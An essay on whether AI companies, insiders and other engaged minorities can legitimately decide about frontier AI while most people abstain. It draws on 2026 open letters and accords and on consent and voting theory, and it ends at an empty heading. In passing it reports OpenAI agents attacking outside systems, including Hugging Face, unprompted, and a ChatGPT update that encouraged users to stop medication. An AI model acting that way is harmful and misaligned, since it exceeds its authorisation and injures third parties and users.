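# Can a small engaged minority legitimately decide about transformative AI while most people stay out?

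## Who decides about frontier AI, and why most people take no part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 a handful of companies build them, most prominently Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with several rivals in China. A few thousand people in those companies, in governments and in campaigns make most of the important decisions about what the systems may do and how fast they improve. Many of them expect to see transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who would live through that change take no part in these decisions.

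An engaged minority takes part in decisions about frontier AI, through office, expertise, money or campaigning. Everyone else stays out by choice, out of ignorance, or because they have no way to take part. Political philosophers have long argued about arrangements like this. It is an open question whether the minority's decisions can be legitimate, and whether the silence of the rest has any significance.

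### The decisions of 2026 and the people who took them

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its AI model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and conduct that the company intends for the model, and it plays a crucial role in training. Five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors share the authorship. Fifteen outsiders helped review it, including two Catholic clergy, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude took no part in it. She points out that Anthropic knows how to ask them, since it helped draw principles for a model from roughly 1,000 ordinary Americans in 2023, and an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude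 users in a single week in 2025.

Two open letters appeared in July. On the 13th, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) gives the organisers' reasoning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and one of the four organisers, Anton Korinek, was on leave from his university at Anthropic. The statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore observes that it mentions society only once, as the beneficiary. Leaving the public out of the call to act suggests whom the signers thought of first, but it proves little about what they would say if asked, because four sentences cannot list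 everybody.

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one. This request is narrower than a call to slow down, which is how people often describe the letter.

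Even inside the companies, few employees signed the letter. On the first evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprinted the results: 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic, 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. Some of the other 96% presumably disagreed. Others may not have seen the letter, worried about their jobs, or been too busy that day. The count doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and the same problem arises on a far larger scale with the general public.

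Within nine hours on 12 September, four chief executives announced a new direction for the industry. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without anyone asking them to, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the essay went up at 10 in the morning, Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman followed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had added his support by 7 in the evening.

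On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

The same few people take part repeatedly. Amodei signed the employees' letter, wrote the September essay, signed the accord, and in November published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation to govern companies like his own. Trask's three companies employ about one in every 300,000 people alive.

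### Who can take part in which decision

These episodes involve at least four kinds of decision: how fast to build AI, what to release, what values to train into it, and what laws to pass. How an ordinary person can take part differs a good deal between them.

No single actor sets the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the race to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat for days. But a hunter who suspects the others are about to leave will settle for a passing hare, and the rest will go hungry. Similarly, a laboratory that slows down has to trust its rivals, and the United States has to trust China, so four chief executives could not settle the matter even if they agreed. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and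 Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were trying to capture regulation. Members of the public can cancel a subscription or write to a legislator, but they have no vote on the pace.

Some insiders find this uncomfortable. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, recalled the company's own position that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress. Amodei argues in his September essay that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation and that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which is less than a say in whether and when companies build it.

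Release decisions belong almost entirely to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the September accord recommends: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these includes the public. Staff may not have much say either. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Hugging Face suffered the attack despite having no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

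The choice of values involves the fewest people of the four kinds of decision. For Claude, it involved a small team, its reviewers and some earlier versions of the model.

Lawmaking is the one kind of decision about frontier AI in which ordinary adults have a formal share, because they elect the lawmakers. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, state legislators treat the summer's incidents as a warning shot. But only Americans can vote for American legislatures, while Anthropic's survey alone reached Claude users in 159 countries. Legislatures are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI companies are also well placed to write the first draft of the rules. Karpf (2026), in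 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let AI companies shape their own regulation, because every one of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit Anthropic and Anthropic can revise them once they get in its way.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy here mainly means the moral right of a person or body to make a decision that binds or affects others. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments measure, is how far people actually accept a decision or decider as rightful.

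An institution can have descriptive legitimacy, meaning that people believe it is legitimate, without having normative legitimacy, meaning that it actually is. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024), which uses these terms, gives the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people rarely re-examine an institution once it is part of their daily lives, software seems objective, and its owners often keep its workings private. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. On this argument, that figure is weak evidence that a billion people have considered OpenAI's authority and approved of it.

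Perceived legitimacy still matters because companies need public support to keep operating. Campaigners who damage a company's standing can therefore change what it does, as they did over sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

Legitimacy also differs from being right. If Amodei's outline for legislation were the best one available, Karpf's objection would be much weaker, because Karpf mainly predicts that self-regulation will turn out badly. An objection based on legitimacy would still apply, since it concerns who was entitled to choose. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on technology keep confusing legitimacy with being right and treat fairness, accuracy or expertise as if these conferred a right to decide.

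The companies can fairly reply that nobody needs the world's permission to design a product, and that the law already lets firms design, sell, hire and fire. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this for powers that a legitimate state has already granted. They are concerned with new relations of power, where either the parties or the kind of power has changed. They cite COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used by American courts, which gave a private firm called Northpointe an influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. The strength of the companies' reply therefore depends largely on whether training values into a widely used AI model is more like designing a car or more like COMPAS. The car comparison seems strained when the product talks with millions of people about their work, health and politics, and when a test that goes wrong can end in an attack on a stranger's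 computers. But the comparison has some merit, and anyone who rejects it should explain which product decisions need special authority and which do not.

### Five reasons for staying out

Abstention looks the same from the outside whatever the reason for it. One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine how abstainers would respond if an official brought them a free and binding ballot on whether to slow AI down.

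Suppose an official brought a ballot on frontier AI to each person who now takes no part. An indifferent person would throw it away. A trusting person would hand it back because they expect the people in charge to choose well, but would want it returned if they lost that confidence. Someone ignorant of the issue didn't know there was anything to decide, and might fill in the ballot after an evening's reading. A resigned person assumes that the companies will do as they please, and would vote only if the official could show that the result would count. An excluded person has been waiting for the ballot and would fill it in immediately.

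Among people who take no part, only those who trust others to decide have done anything like handing over the decision. Those who are resigned or excluded may well object to what is happening. Conduct alone doesn't distinguish these groups, but polls can reveal some of the differences because they reach people who never act.

The reasons also reinforce one another. People who are excluded from a decision have little reason to learn about it, and after years of exclusion they become resigned to having no say. How much each reason matters depends on the kind of decision. Hardly anyone had a way to take part in writing Claude's constitution, so exclusion explains most of that abstention, whatever people's attitudes were. Most adult citizens may vote in a congressional election, so the other four reasons explain more of the abstention there.

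### Rational ignorance and the altruist's reply

The best-known explanation of political ignorance is that it is a sensible choice. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that citizens who would gain from better government may still have no reason to study politics, because learning takes time and a single vote almost never settles an election. People are rationally ignorant when they stay uninformed because their individual influence is worth less to them than the time and effort of learning.

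Some numbers make the point vivid. Suppose an election turns on AI policy, and the right policy would cut a voter's own risk of death by one percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $100,000 to the voter. Suppose also that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated roughly those odds for the states where a vote counted most in the 2008 presidential election, and about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. The informed vote is then worth

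$100,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.01

to the person who casts it. One cent does not pay for reading a leaflet, even though the matter at stake was a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, give the reply. The cent counts only the benefit to the voter, and the policy protects everyone else as well. Count the same benefit to 300 million people and the sum becomes

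$0.01 × 300,000,000 = $3 million.

Parfit argues that a tiny chance deserves attention when the act could affect enough people. Edlin and colleagues add that this holds regardless of the size of the country, because in a larger electorate each vote is less likely to be decisive but the outcome affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel. On this view, ignorance is rational only for people who are self-interested.

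A voter doesn't have to be very unselfish for study to be worthwhile. If ten hours of study cost $200 of someone's time, the study is worthwhile once that person gives a stranger's interests about 1/15,000 of the weight of their own. The $3 million figure assumes that study turns a wrong vote into a right one. If study only raises the chance of choosing the better side from 50% to 60%, the value falls to $300,000 and the required weight rises to 1/1,500, which is still small. Gaining ten points from ten hours may be optimistic on a subject that the organisers of "We Must Act Now" compare to driving in fog.

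A more serious limit is that the altruist's calculation depends on having a vote. Elections bundle AI with taxes, immigration and other issues, so one ballot is less likely to decide AI policy than to decide who wins. The public has no vote at all on how fast AI is developed, which models are released or what values they are given. Outsiders still have a little influence through protest and persuasion, but it can be so small that even multiplying it by 300 million people yields almost nothing. A thoroughly unselfish person might therefore reasonably have ignored the drafting of Claude's constitution, and their silence would not show that they agreed with it.

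Downs also concluded that people follow the policies that affect how they earn their living and neglect those that affect them only as consumers. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. An employee with shares has much more reason to follow AI legislation closely than someone who uses Claude to plan dinners. If Downs was right, an engaged minority that forms by itself will lean towards the industry, even if all its members act in good faith.

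Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), extended the argument from missing knowledge to false belief. People enjoy some beliefs more than others. Drivers give up a false belief about their brakes because it could get them hurt, but a false belief about trade policy does the believer no harm, since one vote won't change the policy. People can therefore keep whichever view flatters them or suits their side. Caplan calls this rational irrationality. It matters for any defence of majority opinion because errors from ignorance alone may be random and cancel out, while errors that people find pleasant tend to point the same way.

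AI risk fits the pattern well. Most people can do next to nothing about it, so they gain nothing from being accurate and are free to believe what makes them feel clever or loyal, or to ignore the subject. These incentives would produce alarm as easily as calm, so we can't use them to tell which side of the argument is mistaken. They also apply to employees of AI labs. If an employee's work raises the risk of human extinction by 0.001%, and we value a life at $10 million, the added risk to the employee's own life costs $100 in expectation. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs with salaries of around $400,000, so a self-interested employee would round the risk to zero. Across the eight billion people now alive, however, the same risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so the altruist's reply applies much more strongly to the people who build frontier AI than to any voter who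 ignores it.

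## The view that silence counts as consent

Consent by default means treating people as having agreed because they did not object. It makes everyday life easier. A waiter refills a glass unless the diner covers it, and the minutes of a meeting stand if nobody corrects them. On this view, the public has agreed to frontier AI in much the same way, because the companies announced their plans years ago, anyone was free to object, and most people carried on with their lives, often while using the products.

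### Locke's traveller and the lawyers' maxim

The classic source of the idea is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can place them under a government. Few people give that consent expressly, so in section 119 he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. Owning land, lodging somewhere for a week, or "barely travelling freely on the highway" is enough.

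Locke also thought it hopeless to wait for everyone to agree to each decision, because illness and business keep some people away from the assembly and those who attend want different things. A defender of the AI companies can make the same argument, since a laboratory that needed the consent of eight billion people would never release anything, even a medical tool that nearly everyone wanted. But Locke's solution was majority rule among people who had already joined a community, which doesn't support letting a few thousand people decide for the rest.

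Lawyers have a similar maxim, that whoever is silent is taken to agree. It is one of 88 legal rules that Pope Boniface VIII issued in 1298. Peters (2022) recounts the history of the collection in *The Rules of Canon Law by Vittorio Bartoccetti*. Another of the rules, more cautious, is that a silent person neither admits nor denies anything. Thomas More relied on the maxim at his trial in 1535, when prosecutors accused him of maliciously keeping silent about Henry VIII's claim to head the English Church. More answered that in law silence meant agreement, although everyone in the room knew that he disagreed.

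The maxim that silence counts as consent usually applies only when the silent person ought to have spoken and was able to. The International Court of Justice applied it with both conditions in *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). In 1908 France had sent Siam, now Thailand, a set of maps that put the temple on the Cambodian side of the border. A Siamese minister thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies, and his government raised no objection for decades. The Court held that Thailand had accepted the line. Siam met both conditions, because a government has a duty to look after its own borders and has diplomats who can object. A bus driver in Lagos has no duty to read OpenAI's release notes and no comparable way to object to them.

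Opt-out rules are the modern version of this view, and organ donation is the usual example. Austria treats adults as donors unless they register an objection, while Germany has required people to sign up. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that 99.98% of people in Austria counted as consenting, compared with 12% in Germany. Most people in both countries had done nothing, so the different defaults surely explain much of the gap.

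Johnson and Goldstein also ran an experiment that supports the defenders of opt-out rules. When they asked Americans online to imagine moving to a new state, 42% became donors if they had to opt in and 82% if they had to opt out. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79% said yes. The opt-out result was therefore close to what people chose when they had to answer. That is a good reason to adopt an opt-out rule, but the evidence comes from the people who answered the question, and the silence of everyone else adds little to it.

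Legislators disagree about how far to trust such defaults. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that European data law requires an affirmative act before consent counts, whereas California generally lets companies collect an adult's data until that person opts out. Under both arrangements, as with Austria's donor register, an individual can refuse and the refusal settles the matter, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with transformative AI.

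### Hume's sleeping passenger

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume replied to Locke that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave the country. Saying that the labourer consents by staying, Hume argued, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to leap into the ocean to leave. Hume thought implied consent was possible only where people believe that the matter depends on their choice.

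Hume applied the point to England's revolution of 1688, which many of his readers regarded as the best example of government by consent. A majority of some seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly, but nobody had given them the choice, and the new government punished those who refused to submit.

Hume's ship analogy fits frontier AI better than it fits eighteenth-century government, because a labourer with some savings and a little French could at least have moved to France. Locke's theory is also hard to apply to AI. He said that an obligation based on tacit consent ends when the person gives up the land or leaves the road, but someone who deletes a chatbot account still faces the same labour market and the same risk of a cyberattack.

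Hume thought governments could have authority without consent. He called consent the best foundation for government where it exists, but said it hardly ever does, and he based authority partly on long possession of power instead. His argument therefore undermines the claim that silence counts as consent, but the engaged minority could still be defended on other grounds. Long possession would hardly support companies founded within the last thirty years.

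### Simmons's conditions

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the philosopher Simmons (1979) improved on Locke's account of tacit consent by working out when such consent is real. In his example, Jones, the chairman of a company board, announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. The members have consented just as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Their consent gives Jones a right he did not have before and obliges them to turn up on Tuesday.

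Simmons gives five conditions for silence to count as consent. People must know that someone is seeking their consent, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and the consequences must not be severe. Silence would not count as consent if a chairman required objectors to perform a perfect back handspring, or if he had them dismissed and imprisoned. It would still count if people were merely nervous about speaking to him.

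| Condition | Using a chatbot | A lab announces a new model | Not voting when AI policy is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know that someone is seeking their consent | Yes for the terms of service, no for the company's wider plans | No, the company is telling them, not asking | No, the ballot asks them to choose lawmakers |
| They have a stated time and way to object | No, they can only stop using it | No, and the model is often on sale the same day | Yes |
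| They can object easily | They can easily leave, but have no simple way to oppose the wider plans | They can complain online, but nobody has to answer | Usually yes for citizens, no for foreigners |
| They do not suffer badly for it | Usually true, less so where an employer expects them to use it | True for outsiders, less certain for the lab's own staff | Usually true |

The case for treating silence as consent is weakest when a company announces a new model. People do sometimes object successfully after a release. In April 2025 OpenAI quietly changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. The company reversed the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, present this partly as a warning. The complaints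 worked because the fault affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots, which spread. A less striking fault that harmed a small group might have gone unnoticed. American patients can report a vaccine's side effects to a public system that looks for patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no equivalent in mainstream use for AI. Even a good one would collect complaints about products already on the market.

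Not voting comes closest to meeting the conditions, since an election has a date, a known procedure and usually no penalty for taking part. But it fails the first condition, because a citizen who stays at home on election day has not been asked about AI, and there is no convention that staying at home means yes.

The philosopher Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating the attempt to vote as the main form of express consent. Herbert Spencer had already mocked the general idea in *Social Statics* (1851), saying that a citizen apparently consents by voting for the winner, by voting for the loser and by not voting at all. If every available act counts as agreement, people have no way to refuse, and Simmons's conditions require that they have one.

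A country could avoid the problem by holding a referendum on AI and announcing beforehand that abstentions would count as approval. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley argues for a public vote, though he admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be. Such a vote might satisfy Simmons for that country's own citizens, but it would not show that people elsewhere had consented.

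Two recent defences of tacit consent are harder to dismiss than Locke's. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. This avoids Hume's objection that staying aboard a ship is not consent when the only alternative is jumping overboard, because a passenger can now dissent by complaining to the captain. Davis treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. Both versions depend on what we can infer from people's silence. If opponents of AI rarely speak up, the absence of dissent is weak evidence of agreement. Once pollsters have asked people what they think, the answers should replace the presumption.

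### Whether using AI is consenting to it

Some people infer from chatbot use that the public has already consented to what AI companies are doing. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and no one forced them to use it. Using a chatbot is an act, so it looks like better evidence of consent than silence. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, sets out this argument and rejects it in *Objection 1* (2024), part of a longer piece on whether AI companies need the public's permission.

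One of Samuel's replies is that consent has to be informed, and few users knew, for instance, that AI's energy demands were leading Google and Microsoft to backslide on their climate pledges. This example is weaker than it looks, because people validly buy shoes and book flights without knowing much about the supply chain, and most purchases would be invalid if they required such knowledge. Ignorance matters more when it concerns what the company will do to the user. Kyi and colleagues report that few people read the notices they click through, that some notices are designed to mislead, and that users end up neither informed nor in control.

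Samuel also argues that people use technologies under pressure, and says that being on X seems important for a journalist's job and that Samuel would otherwise not be there. It is doubtful that this counts as coercion by Simmons's standard, which concerns extreme harm. An office worker who finds Claude mildly useful and would look old-fashioned without it is still choosing to use it. The complaint is much stronger from a freelance translator who would be unable to pay the rent without using it.

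The best reply is that someone who uses AI for help with a grocery list or a translation has not endorsed the attempt to build a general-purpose machine that surpasses human beings. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, says that consent has a scope, so lending a driver your car for one errand does not authorise every journey.

In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which appears in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a notice at a park gate tells visitors that anyone who enters must keep certain rules. Most visitors go in to enjoy themselves and don't think about taking on an obligation. It is natural to say that they should still keep the rules, and a chatbot user should likewise keep reasonable terms of service. But the notice covers conduct in the park and doesn't give the park's owners permission to dam the river that runs through the town.

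ChatGPT's billion monthly users are about an eighth of humanity. Even if each of them had read all of OpenAI's plans and approved, they could not have consented on behalf of the other seven-eighths.

### How little silence reveals

Suppose a population contains 1,000 supporters of a laboratory's plans and 1,000 opponents. Speaking up takes effort and seldom changes anything, so 95% of the supporters and 94% of the opponents say nothing. That leaves 950 silent supporters and 940 silent opponents. The chance that a silent person is a supporter is

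950 / (950 + 940) = 50.3%.

Before noticing the silence, an observer would have said 50%.

More silence isn't much better evidence of what the public thinks. An observer who knew both rates exactly could in principle calculate the division of opinion from the total number of silent people. But with these figures, an error of half a percentage point in the two rates could make an evenly divided public look unanimous.

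By the first evening, about 4% of staff at three companies had signed the July letter from AI company employees. Suppose that half of all staff agreed with it and that only people who agreed would sign. Then out of every 100 employees, 96 did not sign, and 46 of those agreed with the letter. Learning that a particular employee hadn't signed should lower the estimated chance that they agreed from 50% to about 48%. It would be unreasonable to report that 96% of staff had rejected the letter, and equally odd to report that people who have never written to a legislator about AI have accepted the technology.

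Silence is informative when opponents would probably have spoken. Suppose a board is evenly divided, and 99% of supporters but only 20% of opponents stay quiet when the chairman asks for objections. A silent member then has an 83% chance of being a supporter. Simmons's conditions matter partly because they make opponents more likely to speak. Rational ignorance has the opposite effect, because people who have never studied a plan cannot object to it.

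Even perfect evidence that people approve would not show that they consent. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, Simmons separates consent as an attitude, which is approval, from consent as an act that changes people's rights. If a woman is happy for her neighbour to borrow her ladder but he takes it without asking, he has still taken it without her consent. The fact that she doesn't mind afterwards is only a reason not to complain.

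### What people would or should agree to

A defender can concede all this and say that people would agree if asked, or at least that they should. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of this idea. They appeal to what fully rational people would accept, to what actual people could or would have accepted if pressed, and to what people would have agreed to had they been able, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. The entry counts only the third as real justification by consent. The other two are ways of arguing that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whatever anyone has agreed to.

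The surgeon may guess what an unconscious patient wants because the patient cannot answer. AI companies can ask most of the people they affect, and Anthropic has already surveyed its users on a large scale. A company that chooses to guess anyway has a weaker excuse than the surgeon.

Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in *The Original Position* (1973), in reply to John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from a contract that people would make if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday he would have sold a painting for $100 because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth a great deal. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday. The example fits AI well because people's answers may change sharply as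 they learn what the systems can do. Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to reasons for thinking an arrangement fair, but the agreement adds no support to those reasons.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) offers a cleverer fallback, normative consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant starts organising help for the injured and orders an unhurt passenger to do as she says, but he refuses. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so the passenger is under her authority just as if he had agreed. On this theory, people can sometimes be under an authority they never accepted, because it would have been wrong to refuse it.

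The example is persuasive because the injuries are plain to see, helping is a small burden for the passenger, and one trained person is giving the orders. In frontier AI, several people are giving orders and they disagree, as Amodei's call to slow down and the White House accord showed within weeks of each other. Estlund's principle also concerns a duty to obey. It might support a temporary limit on training new models, if the danger were clear enough that a company would be wrong to refuse. It applies much less well to the companies' own plans, because the companies are asking the public to bear a risk, possibly an irreversible one, rather than to follow an instruction.

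An enthusiast could answer that refusing is wrong here too, because the same systems may cure diseases that kill millions of people a year. Someone who expects those systems to cause a catastrophe will say that agreeing would be wrong. We cannot settle which of them is right without knowing whether the plan is good, so normative consent cannot give the companies a right to proceed while that is still in dispute.

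## The view that abstaining hands the choice to the better informed

People who cannot judge a plan for AI may still know that others can. On this view, those who stay out leave the choice to people who understand it better, as a passenger leaves the landing to the pilot, without having agreed to anything. Everyone then gets a better result than if the abstainers had taken part. Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds, and the conditions are stricter than they may seem.

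### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for a governor but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. The amendment came first on the ballot, so fatigue does not explain the gap. Nearly a million people who were already at the polls left it blank, although filling it in would have taken almost no effort.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, explained how abstaining could be sensible for an uninformed voter. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. If the informed voters all back the right option, the count can be that close only because other people are voting for the wrong one. An uninformed person who casts the deciding vote is therefore more likely to overrule the informed than to help them. The idea comes from auctions, where a company that wins an oil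 lease learns, by winning, that its rivals all thought the oil was worth less.

Suppose three people must choose between options A and B by majority vote, and all three want the right one. A has a 60% chance of being right. One person knows which option is right, and the other two know only the odds.

If both uninformed people vote for A, then A always wins and the group is right 60% of the time. If one votes for A and the other abstains, the group is right whenever A is right. When B is right there is a tie, and a coin toss gives the right answer half the time:

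0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

If the other two abstain, the informed person decides alone and the group is right 100% of the time. If they vote for the likelier option instead, the group's chance of being right falls by forty percentage points, even though most of us would think we were doing our best by voting that way.

Abstaining isn't always the best way to let the informed decide. A partisan who always votes for A could replace one of the uninformed people. If the remaining uninformed person then abstains, the group is right 80% of the time, as before. If that person votes for B, the two votes cancel out, the informed person decides, and the group is always right. The uninformed person should therefore vote for B, even though they think it is probably wrong.

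The same thing happens in the large elections that Feddersen and Pesendorfer analyse. Some uninformed voters vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, to offset the other side's advantage, and the rest abstain. In their example, 36% of the electorate always votes for one candidate, 28% always votes for the other, and 36% are independents who want the better candidate to win. Only a tenth of the independents know who that is. About 24% of the electorate abstains, but in a large enough election the better candidate almost always wins.

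The result has held up well. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse*, corrected an error in the proof of its main proposition. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2009) tested the result experimentally in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*. Their subjects offset the partisans less than the theory predicted, but turnout and margins of victory were close to its predictions.

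People may even defer too much. In *Let the experts decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2011) found that when the gap in knowledge was large, the less informed largely abstained, which was best for the group. When the gap was smaller and the group would have done better with everyone voting, the less informed still abstained about half the time.

Deferring to a better-informed person can make a group less accurate. Suppose 101 people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone instead defers to one person who is right 70% of the time, the group will be right only 70% of the time. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, therefore concludes that people with moderate expertise should keep voting even when there are many experts. Staff at an AI company know far more than a nurse about how a model works,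 but the nurse may know more about how it will affect a hospital ward, and the group loses that knowledge if the nurse doesn't take part.

### When the informed want something else

The case for abstaining assumes that informed people want what everyone else wants. Suppose instead that, with probability *q*, the informed person in the example wants B whatever the truth, perhaps because B pays better. If the other two abstain, the group gets the right answer whenever the informed person is unbiased. Otherwise it gets B, which is right 40% of the time. The chance of a right answer is

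(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 1 − 0.6*q*.

Voting for A gives 60%, so abstaining is better only while *q* is below two thirds.

This seemingly generous allowance for bias depends on how little the two abstainers know. If A is right with probability *p*, abstaining is better only while *q* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*. That limit is a third when *p* is 75% and a ninth when *p* is 90%. People who already have good reason to favour A should therefore tolerate much less bias from those who know more.

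The calculation also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Let A mean waiting and B mean releasing a powerful new model, and suppose a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a wrong release does 10. Voting for A has a 40% chance of causing a needless delay, so its expected harm is 0.4. Abstaining has a 0.6*q* chance of leading to a wrong release, so its expected harm is 6*q*. Abstaining is then better only if *q* is below one fifteenth, or about 7%.

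Many of the people who know most about frontier AI have a salary, a career or a large block of shares that depends on B. This doesn't mean *q* is close to 1. Employees of AI companies would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and more than a thousand of them signed July's letter on pacing, which is hard to explain by greed. But a *q* of 10% is easy to believe, and that would be too high if a wrong release were ten times as bad as a delay.

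Outsiders who can hear the informed person's advice before they vote have a better option than abstaining. In the example, an informed person who recommends A must be unbiased, because a biased one never does. If *q* is one half and the informed person recommends B, then B is right only 57% of the time. People should therefore give the most weight to insiders who argue against their own interests, but such insiders are hard to recognise. Amodei's call to slow down seemed to go against his interests, since his company, Anthropic, sells AI, but in Karpf's view it served the company.

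In a laboratory experiment, Morton and Tyran (2015, *Corruption in Committees*) found that non-experts were significantly less likely to abstain when the experts might be corrupt. But the public has no such clear warning about the people who build AI, and has to guess whether to trust them.

Interests can also conflict more deeply than when someone is paid to choose B. Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, consider two groups who react to the same facts in opposite ways. Suppose we learned that AI would soon do most office work at a tenth of the present cost. A shareholder in an AI company might then want to speed up AI development, while an office worker might want to slow it down. Becoming better informed would make each of them more likely to choose what harms the other.

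Kim and Fey find that uninformed members of the larger group can still face the swing voter's curse, but uninformed members of the smaller group do better by voting. In some cases, two thirds of the electorate dislike the result. In the three-person example, if there is a chance *q* that the informed person wants the opposite of what the others want, abstaining gets the others the result they want with probability 1 − *q*. This beats voting for A only while *q* is below 40%. Polls are needed to estimate how often the engaged and everyone else disagree about AI.

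Abstainers in a real election leave the choice to everyone who votes, which includes not only the informed but also partisans and people who are confidently mistaken. The public has no vote on most decisions about frontier AI, so abstaining cannot improve those decisions in the way that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe.

### The duty not to vote badly

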